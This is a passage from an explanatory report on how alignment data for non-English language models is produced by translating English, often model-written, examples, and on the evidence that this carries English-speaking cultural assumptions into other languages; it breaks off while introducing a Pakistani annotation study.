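# Cultural homogenization from translating English model-written alignment data

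## What is alignment data, and why is it translated from English?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they turn the result into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests, all in a recognisable tone. Alignment data is the data used in post-training, and it consists of example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better.

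Developers produce much of the alignment data for languages other than English by translating English examples, many of them written by another model. A suspected side effect is cultural homogenization, in which a model's answers in Swahili, Korean or Arabic rest on the same assumptions as its answers in English and don't reflect the differences between the people who speak those languages.

### From continuing text to answering questions

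The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference between pretraining and post-training with an example. When asked for the capital of France, a model that has only been pretrained may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as a list of quiz questions would. After post-training, it replies that the capital is Paris. The model had already learned this fact in pretraining, and post-training taught it to answer the question.

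Developers teach that habit with demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt with one answer for the model to imitate. For example, the prompt might be "My parents expect me to take over the family shop, but I want to study. What should I do?" The answer might say that the choice is the user's own and suggest a kind but firm way to tell the parents. The training software changes the model slightly to make each word of the answer more probable after the words before it. It skips the words of the prompt because developers only want the model to predict replies. Lambert estimates that around a million prompts can prepare a model for excellent results in the later training steps.

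A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. In the shop example, a second answer might suggest asking an uncle to speak to the parents first and looking for an arrangement that keeps the business in the family. A judge reads both answers and marks the first as better.

There are two common ways to use such pairs. In the older one, developers train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single number. Only the gap between two numbers counts. In the standard formula, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

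P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores therefore predict an even split, and a gap of two points predicts that A wins about 88 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. If the reward model gives the firm answer 1.5 and the uncle answer −0.5, it has learned the judge's preference in the shop example. Developers then have the language model answer new prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to shift the language model towards high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

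Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, does not use the separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model from before this step and measures how much training has changed each answer's probability relative to that copy. If the firm answer has become twice as probable and the uncle answer half as probable, and the method's one strength setting is 1, the predicted preference for the firm answer is 80 per cent. The next adjustment raises that figure.

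Both methods record which answer the judge preferred, but not why. Lambert notes that in some early work people rated the strength of their preference on an eight-step scale, but the developers reduced these ratings to better or worse before training the reward model. If the judge preferred the firm answer only because its sentences were clearer, training still pushes the model towards telling people that such choices are theirs alone, as well as towards writing clear sentences.

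### When a model writes the examples

At first, people wrote the answers and marked the better one in each pair. Now models do much of this work. A teacher model writes answers that a student model learns from, and a judge model picks the better of two answers. Models also write prompts. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, such as that answers should be truthful and should not encourage violence. A judge model then picks the answer that fits the principles better, so people influence each choice only through the wording of the list.

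Price explains much of the shift from people to models. Lambert puts a single human preference judgement at about $1 or more in 2026, sometimes above $10, and a judgement from a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o at under one cent. At those rates, a hundred thousand comparisons cost about $100,000 or more from people and less than $1,000 from a model, and a developer who collects them in thirty languages pays thirty times as much. Quality explains the rest. Lambert dates the shift to the generation of GPT-4, when models became reliable enough to write and judge without constant correction. He thinks teacher models have largely replaced people for writing demonstrations, except on the hardest reasoning problems. The case for replacing people is less settled for preference pairs. Academic studies find that judge models do about as well as people, but the leading companies still treat human judgements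 as an advantage worth protecting.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model-written preference data is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while model-written data is low-noise and high-bias. When many people label data, some of their individual biases cancel out, but a single judge model repeats its biases across all its labels. For the question of culture, this probably matters more than the difference in price, because a student model can pick up a consistent bias. Human labelling does not guarantee variety, since companies hire particular workforces in particular places. Lambert lists the make-up of those workforces among the field's open questions.

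### Why English comes first

The most obvious reason for translating from English is that other languages have less data. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* that the major collections of demonstrations centred on English, while those in other languages were modest in size and variety. Two years later, *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) still called post-training predominantly English-centric. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes adding machine-translated public instructions to native sources because native digital text is scarce in Wolof, a language of Senegal and its neighbours. Native speakers checked the translations, but the paper calls the result imperfect supervision that native sources must counterbalance. Good native text for pretraining is also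 scarce. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which translates pretraining text into 36 languages, contrasts good English text in translation with the much smaller pool of native text that would pass an equally strict quality filter.

Collecting new native-language data takes a lot of labour. Aya, the best-known attempt, asked volunteers around the world to write prompts and answers in their own languages, and it took a year. By contrast, *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (2026) used a cheap OpenAI model to write about 200,000 English items and then translate them into Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

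Developers also have reason to think that their teacher models work best in English. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) warns that developers tend to pick the largest model available as teacher, although it may have significant gaps in other languages and will pass its weaknesses on to the student. Writing in English and translating afterwards seems to avoid this problem, because the teacher writes in its strongest language and only the translation step depends on the weaker one. Developers tend to keep using English with judge models too. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends keeping the scoring instructions in English even when developers train the judge on material in another language.

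Another reason is cross-lingual transfer, in which a change trained in one language also appears in others. A model that learns to follow instructions from English demonstrations will often follow them in Spanish too, without any Spanish demonstrations. *IKS-Instruct* (2026), which presents a training set on Indian knowledge systems, credits Muennighoff and colleagues with showing that English demonstrations transfer effectively in multilingual models, but that native data gives better results on non-English tasks. Most developers have treated the first finding as a reason to start with English. But transfer may not be limited to skills. If a model's habit of answering questions carries over to another language, the attitude it learned to answer with might too.

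### What may travel with the words

Even a perfect translation preserves the choices that a person or model made in creating the example, including which questions are worth asking, what an answer should weigh, whose interests come first and which of two answers is better. If the shop example is translated into Hindi, the preferred answer still tells the reader that the choice is entirely their own, and the answer about the uncle is still marked as worse. A Hindi-speaking judge might or might not have agreed, but no one consulted one. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Cohere, says that translated prompts reflect "the needs, assumptions, and discourse patterns of English speakers".

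Post-training teaches habits of response, such as opening advice by affirming the reader's independence, so translated data can affect a model culturally even if it adds hardly any knowledge. Before running their own tests, Chen and colleagues set out a reasonable argument that the faults of translated data might never reach the model. Earlier research had suggested that post-training on demonstrations is superficial, meaning that the model mainly learns the form a response should take and gains hardly any knowledge. But habits like affirming independence are part of that form. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he rejects the conclusion that the change is only superficial.

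Whether the worry is justified depends on what might be exported, and there are three candidates. One is topics and facts. Mora and colleagues give a toy example of an English prompt about Thanksgiving dishes. If the prompt is translated into German but keeps the English name of the holiday, the answer lists American food. If the name is replaced with *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, the answer lists bread, fruit, pumpkin and potato dishes. Localization changes the content to fit the society as well as the language, so their localized prompt is about Christmas in Germany, since Christmas matters more there.

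Another is moral and political stances, such as what a person owes their parents, whether the state should execute murderers, and how much a wife may decide for herself. The shop example belongs here. No reference work settles it, and two well-informed people can label the pair differently.

The last is manner of address, meaning how blunt, warm or deferential a reply is. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins by saying how stressful that sounds. The practical advice is nearly the same, but readers in different places will differ over which reply is kind and which is intrusive. A translator working into German or Japanese must also choose a level of politeness, which the English "you" does not specify. Manner is different from fluency, which is whether the text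 reads as though a native speaker wrote it. Researchers call the stiff style of translated text translationese, and a reply can be full of it without expressing any foreign opinion.

A model can know a culture's customs without reflecting its values. It may know exactly what a Korean family serves at the autumn festival and still counsel a Korean student as an American school counsellor would. *See It from My Perspective* (2024) separates Western bias in a model's knowledge of the world from Western bias in its values, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) also discusses cultural knowledge and values separately. Many studies use "culture" for both, a word that the 2026 paper says language researchers rarely define. The distinction matters for evaluation because a quiz on local customs tests knowledge, while an opinion survey tests stances. Neither detects a reply that talks down to its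 reader.

### What "Western" means

Researchers usually call the culture they suspect of spreading "Western" or "WEIRD", which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, 2025). The acronym comes from psychology, and *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) traces it to a 2010 study by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who objected that research on a narrow group of people was being treated as research on human beings in general.

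*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines Western bias in language models as a systematic tendency to fall back on values, norms, practices, and names of people or things associated with the West, even when the prompt names no culture or names a non-Western one. A model that assumes an American setting when the user has given none has a cultural default. It is arguably worse if the model still assumes an American setting after the user has mentioned Lagos, because it is then ignoring what it was given.

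*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, found that most used a simpler proxy for culture: 37 used geographical region, 35 used language and 17 used both. These studies typically compare one region or language with a "dominant" one, usually Western or American culture, or simply English. The survey calls this sociologically problematic, because the West contains as many different groups and practices as anywhere else, but useful for showing what models leave out. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses "Western" for models whose answers to ten questions from a values survey place them near WEIRD populations on a two-dimensional map.

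Germany is Western under all of these definitions, but the Thanksgiving prompt still doesn't fit there. The exported culture in that case is American, so "Western" is too broad. In other cases, "Western" may describe little more than a difference between English text and all other text, so the population the researchers chose for comparison is more informative than the label.

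## How is translated alignment data made, and where do values enter?

Making translated alignment data involves choosing the questions, writing the answers, deciding which answers are better and translating the text into the language the model will use. Developers divide these jobs between people and models in different ways, and the data picks up assumptions from the people or models that do each one.

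In this invented example, an English demonstration has the prompt "My mother is 78 and is struggling to live on her own. I work full time in another city. What should I do?" The answer is "Start by asking your mother what she wants. Compare home-care services with assisted living near her, and work out what you can afford. Look after yourself too. It's fine to set limits on how much you take on."

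A developer wants to use this demonstration to train an assistant for Indonesian speakers. The question assumes that an elderly woman lives alone and that one child has to solve the problem. The answer assumes that families buy care, that the mother's wishes come first and that a child may limit their obligations to her. Many Indonesians might agree with all of this, but the procedures differ in whether Indonesian speakers, or text they wrote, have any influence on the advice.

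### Translating the questions and the answers

The simplest procedure is to finish the demonstration in English and then translate all of it. *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did this for 26 languages, from Russian and Chinese to Nepali and Kannada. The team started with Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 English instructions. Alpaca's makers had begun with 175 English instructions written by people, shown an OpenAI model a few at a time, asked it for new ones and kept only those that differed enough from the rest. Lai and colleagues added 30 starting instructions and used the same process to produce another 106,000, for a total of 158,000. ChatGPT then translated each instruction, any accompanying text and the answer.

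The topics in all 26 languages therefore come from 205 English instructions and what an OpenAI model generated from them. Many have little to do with values. Requests to generate or rewrite a sentence or a story were among the most common in the new material.

Lai and colleagues translated the answers instead of asking ChatGPT to write them in each language because they expected its known faults, such as inventing facts, making mathematical mistakes and showing bias, to get worse outside English. They also saw a benefit in having the same content in every language, which made performance easier to compare.

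For the same reason, they instructed ChatGPT to convey all the content of the original, sound natural to native speakers and add no explanations. The Indonesian answer about the mother therefore has to recommend assisted living, even if a family in a small town couldn't find any. The translator still chooses how politely to address the reader, but can't change the advice.

Lai and colleagues tested the resulting models on ChatGPT's translations of three English benchmarks covering school science, common sense and academic subjects. For one of the two base models, the average score on the science questions rose from 28.2 per cent before post-training to 28.4 after training on demonstrations and 30.0 after reinforcement learning. These tests measure skill and knowledge reasonably well, but they wouldn't detect any difference in the advice about the mother.

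The original demonstrations don't have to come from a model. For a dataset called Lima-X, the Lamarr Institute's *Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* translated about 1,000 hand-picked English demonstrations, both questions and answers, into German, French, Italian and Spanish.

SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, also uses data translated from English. According to a survey of published pipelines by Miranda and colleagues, Qwen 32B generated most of SEA-LION's data in English, and Google's Gemma 2 27B then translated it. Qwen is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and its English text may not reflect the same assumptions as an American model's, so calling the data "Western" without testing it would be a guess.

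### Translating only the questions

In another common procedure, developers translate the prompts and have a model answer them in the target language. For *Bactrian-X*, Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) combined the 52,000 Alpaca instructions with 15,000 from Dolly, which employees of the American software company Databricks wrote. They removed prompts about programming and used Google Translate to translate the rest into 51 languages. ChatGPT then answered each translated prompt in the language of the prompt. Including the English originals, the dataset has 3.4 million demonstrations in 52 languages.

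Cost was one reason for not translating the answers. Translating the prompts cost about $10,000, while having ChatGPT write the answers cost about $3,000. The answers were roughly three times as long as the prompts, so translating them would have cost perhaps another $30,000 at the same rate. Li and colleagues also worried that translated answers would contain translationese and "non-native answer styles".

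In the constructed example, the translated question still describes a mother who lives alone and one child who has to act. ChatGPT now writes the advice in Indonesian. It might suggest that the siblings meet to decide where she will live, or it might give the same advice as the English answer. The outcome depends on what ChatGPT learned from Indonesian text and on how much its English post-training carries over to Indonesian.

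To check their translated prompts, Li and colleagues translated 100 random examples per language back into English and compared them with the originals using BLEU, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 100. Most languages scored above 40, and Mongolian scored lowest, at 28. They also asked native speakers of six languages to rate the answers for fluency and informativeness. Raters found over 80 per cent of the answers satisfactory in Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese, but gave many Tamil and Burmese answers low marks. Neither check tested whether a native speaker would have given the advice in the answers.

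Li and colleagues left the comparison between translated and newly written answers to future work. The Lamarr Institute researchers later compared the two indirectly by cutting Bactrian-X down to the size of Lima-X. Mid-sized models trained on the reduced Bactrian-X did better in a chat test than those trained on Lima-X. But the two sets contain different questions, and people curated Lima-X while models wrote most of Bactrian-X. The chat test also used questions translated from English, with GPT-4 as the main judge. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about which procedure produces more suitable answers for Germans or Italians.

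### Having a multilingual teacher write both

A teacher model can also write both the question and the answer directly in the target language. In the method Miranda and colleagues call "generate", the teacher takes a few existing demonstrations in, say, Indonesian and writes a new one like them. They compare it with "translate", in which the teacher answers a translated English prompt, and "respond", in which it answers an existing prompt.

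With the first method, the premise of the constructed example can change. After reading several Indonesian demonstrations, the teacher might write a question about how three siblings should share the care of a mother who lives with the eldest. How likely this is depends partly on those demonstrations. Of the 13,928 Indonesian examples that Miranda and colleagues collected, 7,983 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 3,000 came from Cendol, an Indonesian dataset that partly consists of translations of Dolly. Databricks employees wrote Dolly's questions, so some of the Indonesian examples can be translations of what those employees wrote.

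The study's main purpose was to find out which models make good teachers. Ten models wrote demonstrations in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish, with a third of the demonstrations made by each method. Miranda and colleagues then trained student models on the results, 240 in total across all their experiments. Half of a teacher's score came from the variety and fluency of its data and a judge model's ratings of that data. The other half came from how much the students improved on factual and cultural questions, chat and school mathematics.

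Neither a teacher model's size nor its own results on multilingual tests predicted how well it taught. On a scale where 0 marks an average teacher, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.73 on average and Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B scored 0.71. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.14, while Gemma 3 4B, about a seventeenth of its size, scored 0.47.

The score includes some cultural knowledge, because native speakers adapted one of the tests to their own countries, but it doesn't measure values. A teacher could rank first by writing varied, fluent Indonesian while repeating the advice in the English demonstration, so choosing teachers by this score wouldn't keep their cultural biases out of the students.

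Miranda and colleagues also compared the three methods using three of the teachers. In German, all three teachers did best when they wrote both the question and the answer. In Arabic and Indonesian, each did best with one of the other two methods, though Gemma's margin in Indonesian was tiny. This is probably because good examples to imitate are easier to find in German. For languages with fewer resources, they recommend answering existing prompts or translating English ones. That is sensible if the aim is a capable model, but where a language has few prompts of its own, it mostly means importing English questions. The languages with the least native material would then get the most questions built on foreign premises.

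### Starting from an encyclopedia

In *It's All Training* (2026), the company PleIAs describes SYNTH, a corpus that takes its topics from reference works instead of a pool of example questions. Most of its 58,698 source articles come from a list of about 50,000 "vital articles" that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain. The rest include specialised articles on law, medicine and chemistry. The list has five levels of importance. PleIAs gave the top 10,000 articles more weight by using all their sections, and used only the opening summary of the others.

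A Gemma model that PleIAs adapted for the task turns each passage into many different questions, varying the imagined user, the style and the language. Another model receives a question with its source passage and a related passage, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. About 20 per cent of the corpus is in languages other than English, mostly a handful of European ones, but the reasoning is always in English.

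If this recipe were used for Indonesian, a passage on the care of older people might lead to the question about the mother, with the topic drawn from the volunteers' list. The model would reason in English, weighing the daughter's or son's job against the mother's wishes, and write only the final advice in Indonesian. Reasoning in English might influence which considerations shape the advice, even though nobody translated anything.

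No experiment has tested whether the language of SYNTH's reasoning traces affects the advice a model gives. Comparing English traces with traces in the language of the question would show this. The presence of traces does affect answers. When PleIAs retrained a 600-million-parameter model without them, its average on multiple-choice tests hardly changed, from 42.2 to 41.8 per cent, but its average on open-ended tests fell from 24.3 to 22.0 per cent, with large losses on a test of truthfulness.

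SYNTH also serves as both pretraining and alignment data. Models trained on it go through no separate post-training, so they learn facts, how to answer and when to refuse from the same corpus. PleIAs designed about a fifth of the questions to lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer.

### Judging answers in English

Okapi contains rankings as well as demonstrations, and the influence of English is harder to see in the rankings. Lai and colleagues first trained a model on translated demonstrations, then had it write four answers in the target language to each translated prompt. ChatGPT translated the prompt and answers into English and, in the next turn of the same conversation, ranked the translated answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, coherence and naturalness, with no ties. Lai and colleagues did this for 42,000 prompts in each language and used the rankings to train a reward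 model for that language.

Suppose one of the four Indonesian answers to the question about the mother recommends a home-care service and tells the user to set limits, while another suggests bringing the mother to live with the user and asking relatives to share the cost, because she once cared for all of them. Both answers are coherent and respond to the question. None of the three criteria covers what a child owes a parent, so if the judge model rates one answer more "correct", the rating probably reflects the model's own default on that issue.

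The finished preference pair contains only the Indonesian prompt and the two Indonesian answers, with one marked as better. The answers came from a model trained on translated English demonstrations, and ChatGPT judged which was better from English text. Someone who saw only the finished pair might mistake it for an Indonesian preference.

Ranking by way of English could also hide clumsy Indonesian, because ChatGPT judged the naturalness of its own English translation, which might have smoothed out the original. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), which uses a value-labelled corpus that is mostly machine-translated into English, warns that translation may also replace words that carry values with near-synonyms and flatten culturally specific ways of expressing values. The warning is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect and lists doing so as a priority for future work.

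Researchers still train models on these ChatGPT judgments, although the version that made them has been retired. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses 12,000 Okapi samples per language for DPO and 16,000 for reward models.

The procedures divide the work as follows:

| Procedure | Who picks the questions | Who writes the answers | Who ranks the answers | Who translates |
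|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate questions and answers: Lai and colleagues (Okapi demonstrations) | People, for 205 starting instructions, then an OpenAI model, all in English | An OpenAI model, in English | No ranking | ChatGPT |
| Translate questions only: Li and colleagues (Bactrian-X) | An OpenAI model and Databricks employees, in English | ChatGPT, in the target language | No ranking | Google Translate |
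| Teacher writes both: Miranda and colleagues ("generate") | The teacher model, from examples in the target language | The teacher model, in the target language | No ranking | Nobody |
| Write from an encyclopedia: *It's All Training* (SYNTH) | Wikipedia volunteers set most topics; a model writes the questions | A second model, reasoning in English | No ranking | Nobody |
| Judge in English: Lai and colleagues (Okapi rankings) | As for Okapi's demonstrations | The model in training, in the target language | ChatGPT, reading English translations | ChatGPT, into the target language and back |

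### What recent model reports disclose

Translation remains the usual starting point. Nine of the eleven multilingual projects that Miranda and colleagues surveyed use it for at least part of their data. The exceptions are a Thai dataset that a model wrote from Wikipedia passages and an Urdu one that started from a pool of culturally relevant prompts.

Recent projects often combine several procedures. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a model for European languages, describes about 10.6 million post-training examples. About 60 per cent are in English, 20 per cent are in other languages, and 20 per cent are code, mathematics and science. With three English examples for every one in another language, the model probably learns many of its habits by cross-lingual transfer. Developers who align a model only in English rely entirely on this transfer.

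EuroLLM's developers started with public datasets and had several open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, write new answers to the prompts. They then used a single reward model, Skywork-Gemma2-27B, to pick the best answer to each. Using several models to write answers adds variety, but how much of it remains depends on the reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that tell the user to set limits, it can select them from a Chinese model as easily as from an American one. Lambert's warning about the consistent bias of a single judge applies here, although nobody seems to have measured this reward model's cultural bias.

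*Multi-SFT* (2026) compares a multilingual training set with an English one built from the same English sources. Seven of nine models did better on multilingual tests when trained on the multilingual set, and seven of nine did better on English tests when trained on the English set. Developers therefore have good reason to include other languages. But both sets inherit their choice of questions from the English sources, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of that choice.

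*It's All Training* notes that many leading laboratories now build training data from the output of their own models and that none of these datasets is public. So for the most widely used assistants, outsiders can't tell who picks the questions or what language the judge works in.

### Does translation itself change the values?

In all these pipelines, the translator could weaken, strengthen or drop a moral claim. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, tested this for English and Polish with 51,744 social media posts, 17,886 from Reddit and 33,858 from Twitter. Trained annotators had already labelled the English posts using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five types: care, fairness, loyalty, authority (respect for leaders and tradition) and sanctity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated all the posts for about $200.

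Skórski checked the translations in several ways. First, he used a multilingual model that converts sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The average similarity between an English post and its Polish version was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Second, he checked whether posts that were close together in English stayed close together in Polish. The two arrangements matched with a score of 0.86, where 1 would mean they were identical. Third, Claude Sonnet graded about 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts, gave them 8.9 out of 10 on average and found no problems in 94.6 per cent. This is the weakest check, because a Claude Sonnet model also did the translating.

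In the last and most informative check, Skórski trained simple classifiers to detect each moral concern, once on the English posts and once on the Polish ones. He measured them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random post with the label higher than a random post without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. For care in the Reddit posts, the English classifier reached 0.850 and the Polish one 0.843. Across all the moral concerns and groups of posts, the median gap was 0.018, or about two more wrongly ordered pairs in every hundred.

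Authority was a modest exception. Its gap was the largest of the five on both platforms, at 0.016 on Reddit and 0.019 on Twitter, and it reached 0.047 in tweets about the All Lives Matter slogan. Skórski attributes this to a real difference in how Poles express authority, not to translation errors. His data can't show whether he is right, because every Polish sentence in it is a translation. Native Polish ways of talking about authority could affect the results only through the translator's choice of words or the way the classifier's underlying model represents Polish. The exception is still relevant to the ageing mother, because Skórski illustrates authority with a post that begins "Respect your elders".

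The study has a more basic limit, which Skórski acknowledges. The Polish posts kept the labels that annotators had given the English ones, so the classifiers learned to predict how readers of the English text had judged it. The results show that those judgements can be recovered from a Polish translation, but only new labels from native speakers could show whether Polish readers would make the same ones.

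Models can also make political choices when they translate. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes from particular cultures without clearly specifying the target language. The models generally chose a language instead of asking, and changing one charged word in the request, such as "neighbour" or "aggressor", was enough to change their behaviour. Alignment pipelines name the target language, so this exact problem shouldn't arise in them. But a translating model may fill smaller gaps in the same way, such as how respectfully a son should speak to his mother.

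If Skórski's results hold for other languages, translation mostly preserves values, so Indonesian readers get the same stance as the English answer. A translator could replace the advice to set limits with a suggestion to ask the eldest sibling, which might suit more Indonesian families, but that would be localization, and someone would have to decide what the new advice should be.

The usual quality checks don't help here, because they compare the translation with the original. Li and colleagues translated prompts back into English and gave high scores to those that came back in nearly the same words. If a translator had changed the mother who lives alone into one who lives with her eldest son, this check would have counted the change as an error.

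## How much of the English data depends on its culture?

If translation mostly preserves what an English example recommends, the harm it can do depends on how many English examples have cultural content. A demonstration that solves an equation works as well in Indonesian as in English, but one that tells a son when to limit his obligations to his mother may not. Two studies from 2026 counted the cultural examples. One used a model to label millions of items, and the other had Pakistani students read the prompts together with their answers.

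### Labelling 5.6 million items

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used Cohere's Command A model to give each of 5.6 million items from ten datasets one culture label. "Knowledge" covers facts and customs, "preference" covers moral, social and political attitudes, "bias" covers stereotypes, and "dynamics" covers how people behave in a situation, such as what gift to take to an Egyptian wedding. "General culture" covers looser references, such as adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees. Questions about Mount Everest and equations count as "no culture", as does a request to talk in Korean, because language alone doesn't make an item cultural.

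| Dataset | What it is | Items labelled | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Demonstrations, partly model-written | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | User prompts with answers rated by a model | 62,000 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Prompts and answers by volunteers in many countries | 134,000 | 68.0% |

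Sahu and colleagues call the drop in cultural share from pretraining to post-training data a "culture funnel". One cause is the mix of subjects, since mathematics rarely involves culture and makes up 42 per cent of the Dolci items and 89 per cent of OpenThoughts. But the cultural share also falls within subjects. Between CulturaX and Dolci, it falls from 88 to 49 per cent in the humanities and arts, and from 30 to 6 per cent in medicine. If every subject in Dolci were as cultural as it is in CulturaX, Dolci's overall share would be about 35 per cent, so the mix of subjects explains a little over half of the drop.

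Some of the remaining drop probably comes from the method. Command A read whole texts from CulturaX but only the prompts from the post-training sets, and a long web page has more chances to mention a festival or a town than a one-line question. The comparison between Dolci and Aya is fairer because the model read only prompts in both. In its summary of *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Cohere attributes Aya's high share to deliberate collection of culturally grounded material from an international community, so Aya is a poor guide to what people normally ask. ShareLM, a collection of real conversations donated by users, is a better guide, and its share is 23.9 per cent, about twice Dolci's.

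The cultural share of the data doesn't fall at every step. Sahu and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as less cultural than Dolci, but by their own totals it is more cultural, probably because only 4 per cent of it is mathematics.

These percentages are uncertain, partly because Command A labelled almost every translation request as cultural, including one to put a fantasy story title into Brazilian Portuguese. Translation requests make up about 28 per cent of the examples labelled cultural in the three post-training sets and ShareLM combined.

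People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Three native speakers per language labelled a sample of Aya prompts, and Sahu and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha for the culture label ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, while for location it reached 0.94 in traditional Chinese. The annotators chose among seven culture labels, so some disagreements were about the kind of culture, which wouldn't affect the totals. With labels this uncertain, the difference between 12 and 18 per cent means little, but this sort of noise can't easily explain a difference as large as that between 12 and 68.

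Labelling models may also miss culture more often in English material. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 identify which questions from an English academic test require cultural knowledge. Even after they revised its instructions to catch unstated American references and Western philosophical terms, it found only 61.7 per cent of the questions that human annotators considered cultural. For questions first written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, it found 96.2 per cent. If Command A has a similar tendency, it may have undercounted the cultural prompts in Dolci. But GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error, labelling about 15 per cent of the neutral English questions as cultural.

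Most of the cultural items in every dataset fall under "knowledge" or "general culture". The percentages therefore measure topics and facts much more than moral and political stances.

### Why translation leaves the cultural share unchanged

Suppose a developer has 100 English demonstrations, 12 of them cultural, and translates them all into nine languages. The set now contains 1,000 demonstrations in ten languages, and 120 of them are cultural, which is still 12 per cent. These concern the same places as the original 12. If the English set has a question about Thanksgiving but none about Eid, the Arabic translation will too.

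Sahu and colleagues built a dataset for their experiments by translating 50,000 English Dolci prompts into 66 other languages. About 475,000 of its 3.1 million items, or 15 per cent, are cultural. That works out at roughly 7,000 different questions, most of them repeated in dozens of languages.

When Sahu and colleagues added languages to a dataset of native text one at a time, beginning with English, the share of cultural texts levelled off, but the number of places represented kept growing. Among the cultural texts in CulturaX that mention or imply a place, 73 per cent of the Amharic ones concern Ethiopia and 74 per cent of the Portuguese ones concern Brazil. For English, the most common place is the United States, at 18 per cent, followed by India at 8 per cent. A developer who translates English prompts into Amharic gets the English mix of places, with very little about Ethiopia.

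India is the most common place in the cultural items of both CulturaX and Dolci, so that mix isn't simply American. In CulturaX this may partly reflect the sampling, which took equal numbers of texts from every language except English and so gave India's many languages a lot of weight. India's prominence in Dolci needs another explanation.

### Training with culture labels

General post-training data contains some cultural material. Sahu and colleagues tested two ways to make better use of this material with Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters.

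Sahu and colleagues took a version of Tiny Aya that had already gone through post-training and trained it further on the 475,000 cultural items alone. Its accuracy rose only from 70.8 to 71.0 per cent on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if someone's behaviour in a short scene is acceptable in a named country. Its score fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different countries, and by 5.0 points on school mathematics. The researchers call the results disappointing and suggest that data written specifically to cover culture might work better than a filtered general set.

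In the other experiment, they kept all 3.1 million items and wrote the labels into the training text. A request for an email to a boss in Korea, for example, would have labels for its subject, task, kind of culture and place. The labels appeared once after the prompt and again before the answer. They removed the labels from half of the prompts, so the model also had to learn to work them out from the question. They started from a version of Tiny Aya that had only been pretrained, and for comparison trained a second copy on the same data without labels.

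The labels raised accuracy on NormAd by 8.0 points, from 65.4 to 73.4 per cent. They raised the score on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, by 6.0 points to 47.3 per cent, still far below the finished Tiny Aya model's 67.0 per cent. The BLEnD score fell by 1.0 point. This pattern makes sense because the labels add no new facts about any country. They probably help the model identify questions that depend on a place and use what it has already learned.

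The gain on NormAd is fragile, though. It comes from multilingual prompts that the model answered directly. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the version trained with labels scored 64.7 per cent, below the 68.6 per cent of the version trained without them. Each figure comes from a single run. NormAd also names the country in every question, so a high score shows that a model can apply another society's norms when asked to, but it is weak evidence of which society's norms the model applies by default.

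### Sorting examples by hand

For *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026), six Pakistani undergraduates, all native speakers of Urdu and English, sorted items from three English datasets that developers use to train or test assistants. They read the answers as well as the prompts. The datasets were Alpaca, the model-written collection that Okapi and Bactrian-X both draw on; BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers about harmful subjects; and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

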